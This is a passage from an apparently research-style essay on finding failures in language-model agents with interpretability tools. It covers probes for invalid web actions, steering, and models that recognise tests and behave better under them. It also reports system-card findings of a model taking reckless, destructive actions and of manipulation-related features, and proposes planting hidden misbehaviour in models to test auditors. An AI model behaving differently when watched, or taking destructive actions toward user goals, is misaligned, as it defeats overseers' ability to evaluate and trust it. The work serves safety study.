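| Best edit to individual parts of the network | 8.9% | 2.4% |

The steering worked best just as the agent began to name the page element, and was much weaker at the end of the prompt. The format changed only from JSON, a data notation, to a numbered list. This change also made the probe's predictions considerably worse, so the probe had apparently learned something about the JSON format as well as about invalid actions.

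Aghzal and colleagues could not find the mechanism behind the failure. Scrambling the activations for the list of actions often changed what the agent did, but had no effect in the half of valid steps where the agent had used the same element before and could find it in its history. They also applied a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoder had learned its features from ordinary text, and those that differed most between valid and invalid actions had no clear connection to the failure.

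Nobody used these findings to predict a new failure, for example by designing a page on which the agent should fail. The probe only recognised more cases of the kind it had trained on. The failure was also easy to find without inspecting the agent's internals. At a rate of 32.6%, eight randomly sampled actions have a 95% chance of including an invalid one, and a program can check each action against the list. For this agent, the probe may be more useful for preventing invalid actions than for finding them.

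A rarer failure would be a better test of the method. Subhnil and colleagues cite earlier work in which a probe at the end of a question separated competition problems that a model would fail from those it would solve. Reading one position takes much less computation than writing a long solution, so a tester could rank thousands of questions with such a probe and run the model only on those it seems most likely to fail. As with the invalid actions, the ranking would have to predict failure better than easily measured signs of difficulty, such as the length of the question.

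### What developers report before a release

Developers have the access to a model's internals that these methods need, and several of Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude models describe using it. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on Claude Mythos Preview, a sparse autoencoder found features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve users' goals, and that its internals indicated it represented these actions as transgressive at the time. A developer could search many transcripts for such features to decide which transcripts to read.

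Most of the reported uses check whether the model recognises a test and behaves better because of it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the activations that represent being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more often with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other results barely changed.

Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave worse whenever it doesn't suspect a test, in which case the original results were too favourable. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, which might help it in real use too. A developer could check whether the same activations are usually active during real attempts at misuse. If they are, the second explanation becomes more likely. The intervention was also incomplete. It reduced how often the model mentioned being tested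 but had little effect on unspoken recognition.

Test recognition weakens the evidence from even a long run of passes. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never fails those. If 3,000 random tests all pass, the usual rule puts the failure rate below 0.1%. But only about 300 of the tests were informative, so the real limit is about 1%. If the model recognises every test, the passes put no limit on the failure rate. A reliable probe for test recognition would help because testers could discard the recognised tests and write more realistic ones.

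It is hard to tell how reliable current measures of test recognition are. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's card, points out that the model mentioned being tested more often than its predecessors did, while Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed the opposite. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 also mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Reading a model's written reasoning is easier than reading its activations but less dependable, because some of the reasoning may never appear in the text, as *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that test recognition is more common than the company believes.

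Outsiders can verify little of this, since repeating the experiments requires the models' weights. The outside testing mentioned in Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 supported the company's assessment of how well the models can do AI research, but a test of capabilities can't confirm what a feature represents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did the outside testing for Mythos 5.1, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists another METR report on capabilities in the card of November 2026.

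In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the reason it gave came from the models' behavior rather than from inspecting their internals.

### What carries over from game agents

Some lessons from games also apply to language-model agents. A probe needs to be compared with a simple baseline, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the length of a solution. A value estimate can be too high in exactly the cases where the agent fails. An experimenter can change an agent's behaviour through its activations without fully understanding how it makes its choices, as the web and Sokoban agents show.

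Changing the situation is harder. In Breakout, an experimenter can move a tunnel and leave everything else alone, but a tester can't set the state of a live website this way. Even a small change can make the agent's later actions very different. When Aghzal and colleagues removed the action that the web agent had correctly chosen, it made an invalid choice in 38% of cases. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time, so the experimenters could no longer compare activations between the runs step by step. A maths solution is easier to work with, because the text is the entire state and the tester can restart from any point in it.

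Failures also develop over longer runs. An agent repairing software, for instance, may misdiagnose the problem early on, act sensibly on that misdiagnosis for many steps, and fail only at the end. Aghzal and colleagues point out that many current methods look for a cause in a few parts of the network at one moment, which suits a single answer better than a long run.

Test recognition has no real counterpart in the game experiments, and it gives testers a strong reason to look inside language models. But Barez and colleagues say it is still unclear whether current methods are good enough to find the failures that behavioural tests miss.

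### Testing inspection on agents that behave better under test

Two experiments would answer most of this. For ordinary failures, an experimenter could run an open-weight web agent on local copies of websites, which can be reset after every run. One group would contain the tasks that a probe at the end of the prompt rates as most likely to fail. Other groups would be chosen at random, by simple features such as page length, and by a large language model that reads the task and predicts whether the agent will fail. If the agent fails 30% of the tasks chosen by the probe and 20% of those chosen by the best alternative, about 290 tasks per method would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experimenter should then repeat the comparison with the same probe on new websites and with a new prompt format, because changing the format alone weakened the probe in the existing study.

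To study failures that a model hides during tests, an experimenter could train several models to misbehave only when nothing in the text suggests a test, and leave others normal. Two teams of testers would get the same time and computation, but only one would get the weights. The other could only run the models. At first, all the tests would contain the usual signs of a test, so the planted behaviour would never appear. Each team would have to identify the flawed models and write a realistic task that triggers the flaw. The experimenter would also run every proposed task on the normal models to count false alarms. If the team with the weights found more of the planted flaws, outside auditors would have a good reason to ask for the weights. If the other team did as well by writing more realistic tasks, improving the tests would matter more than getting the weights.
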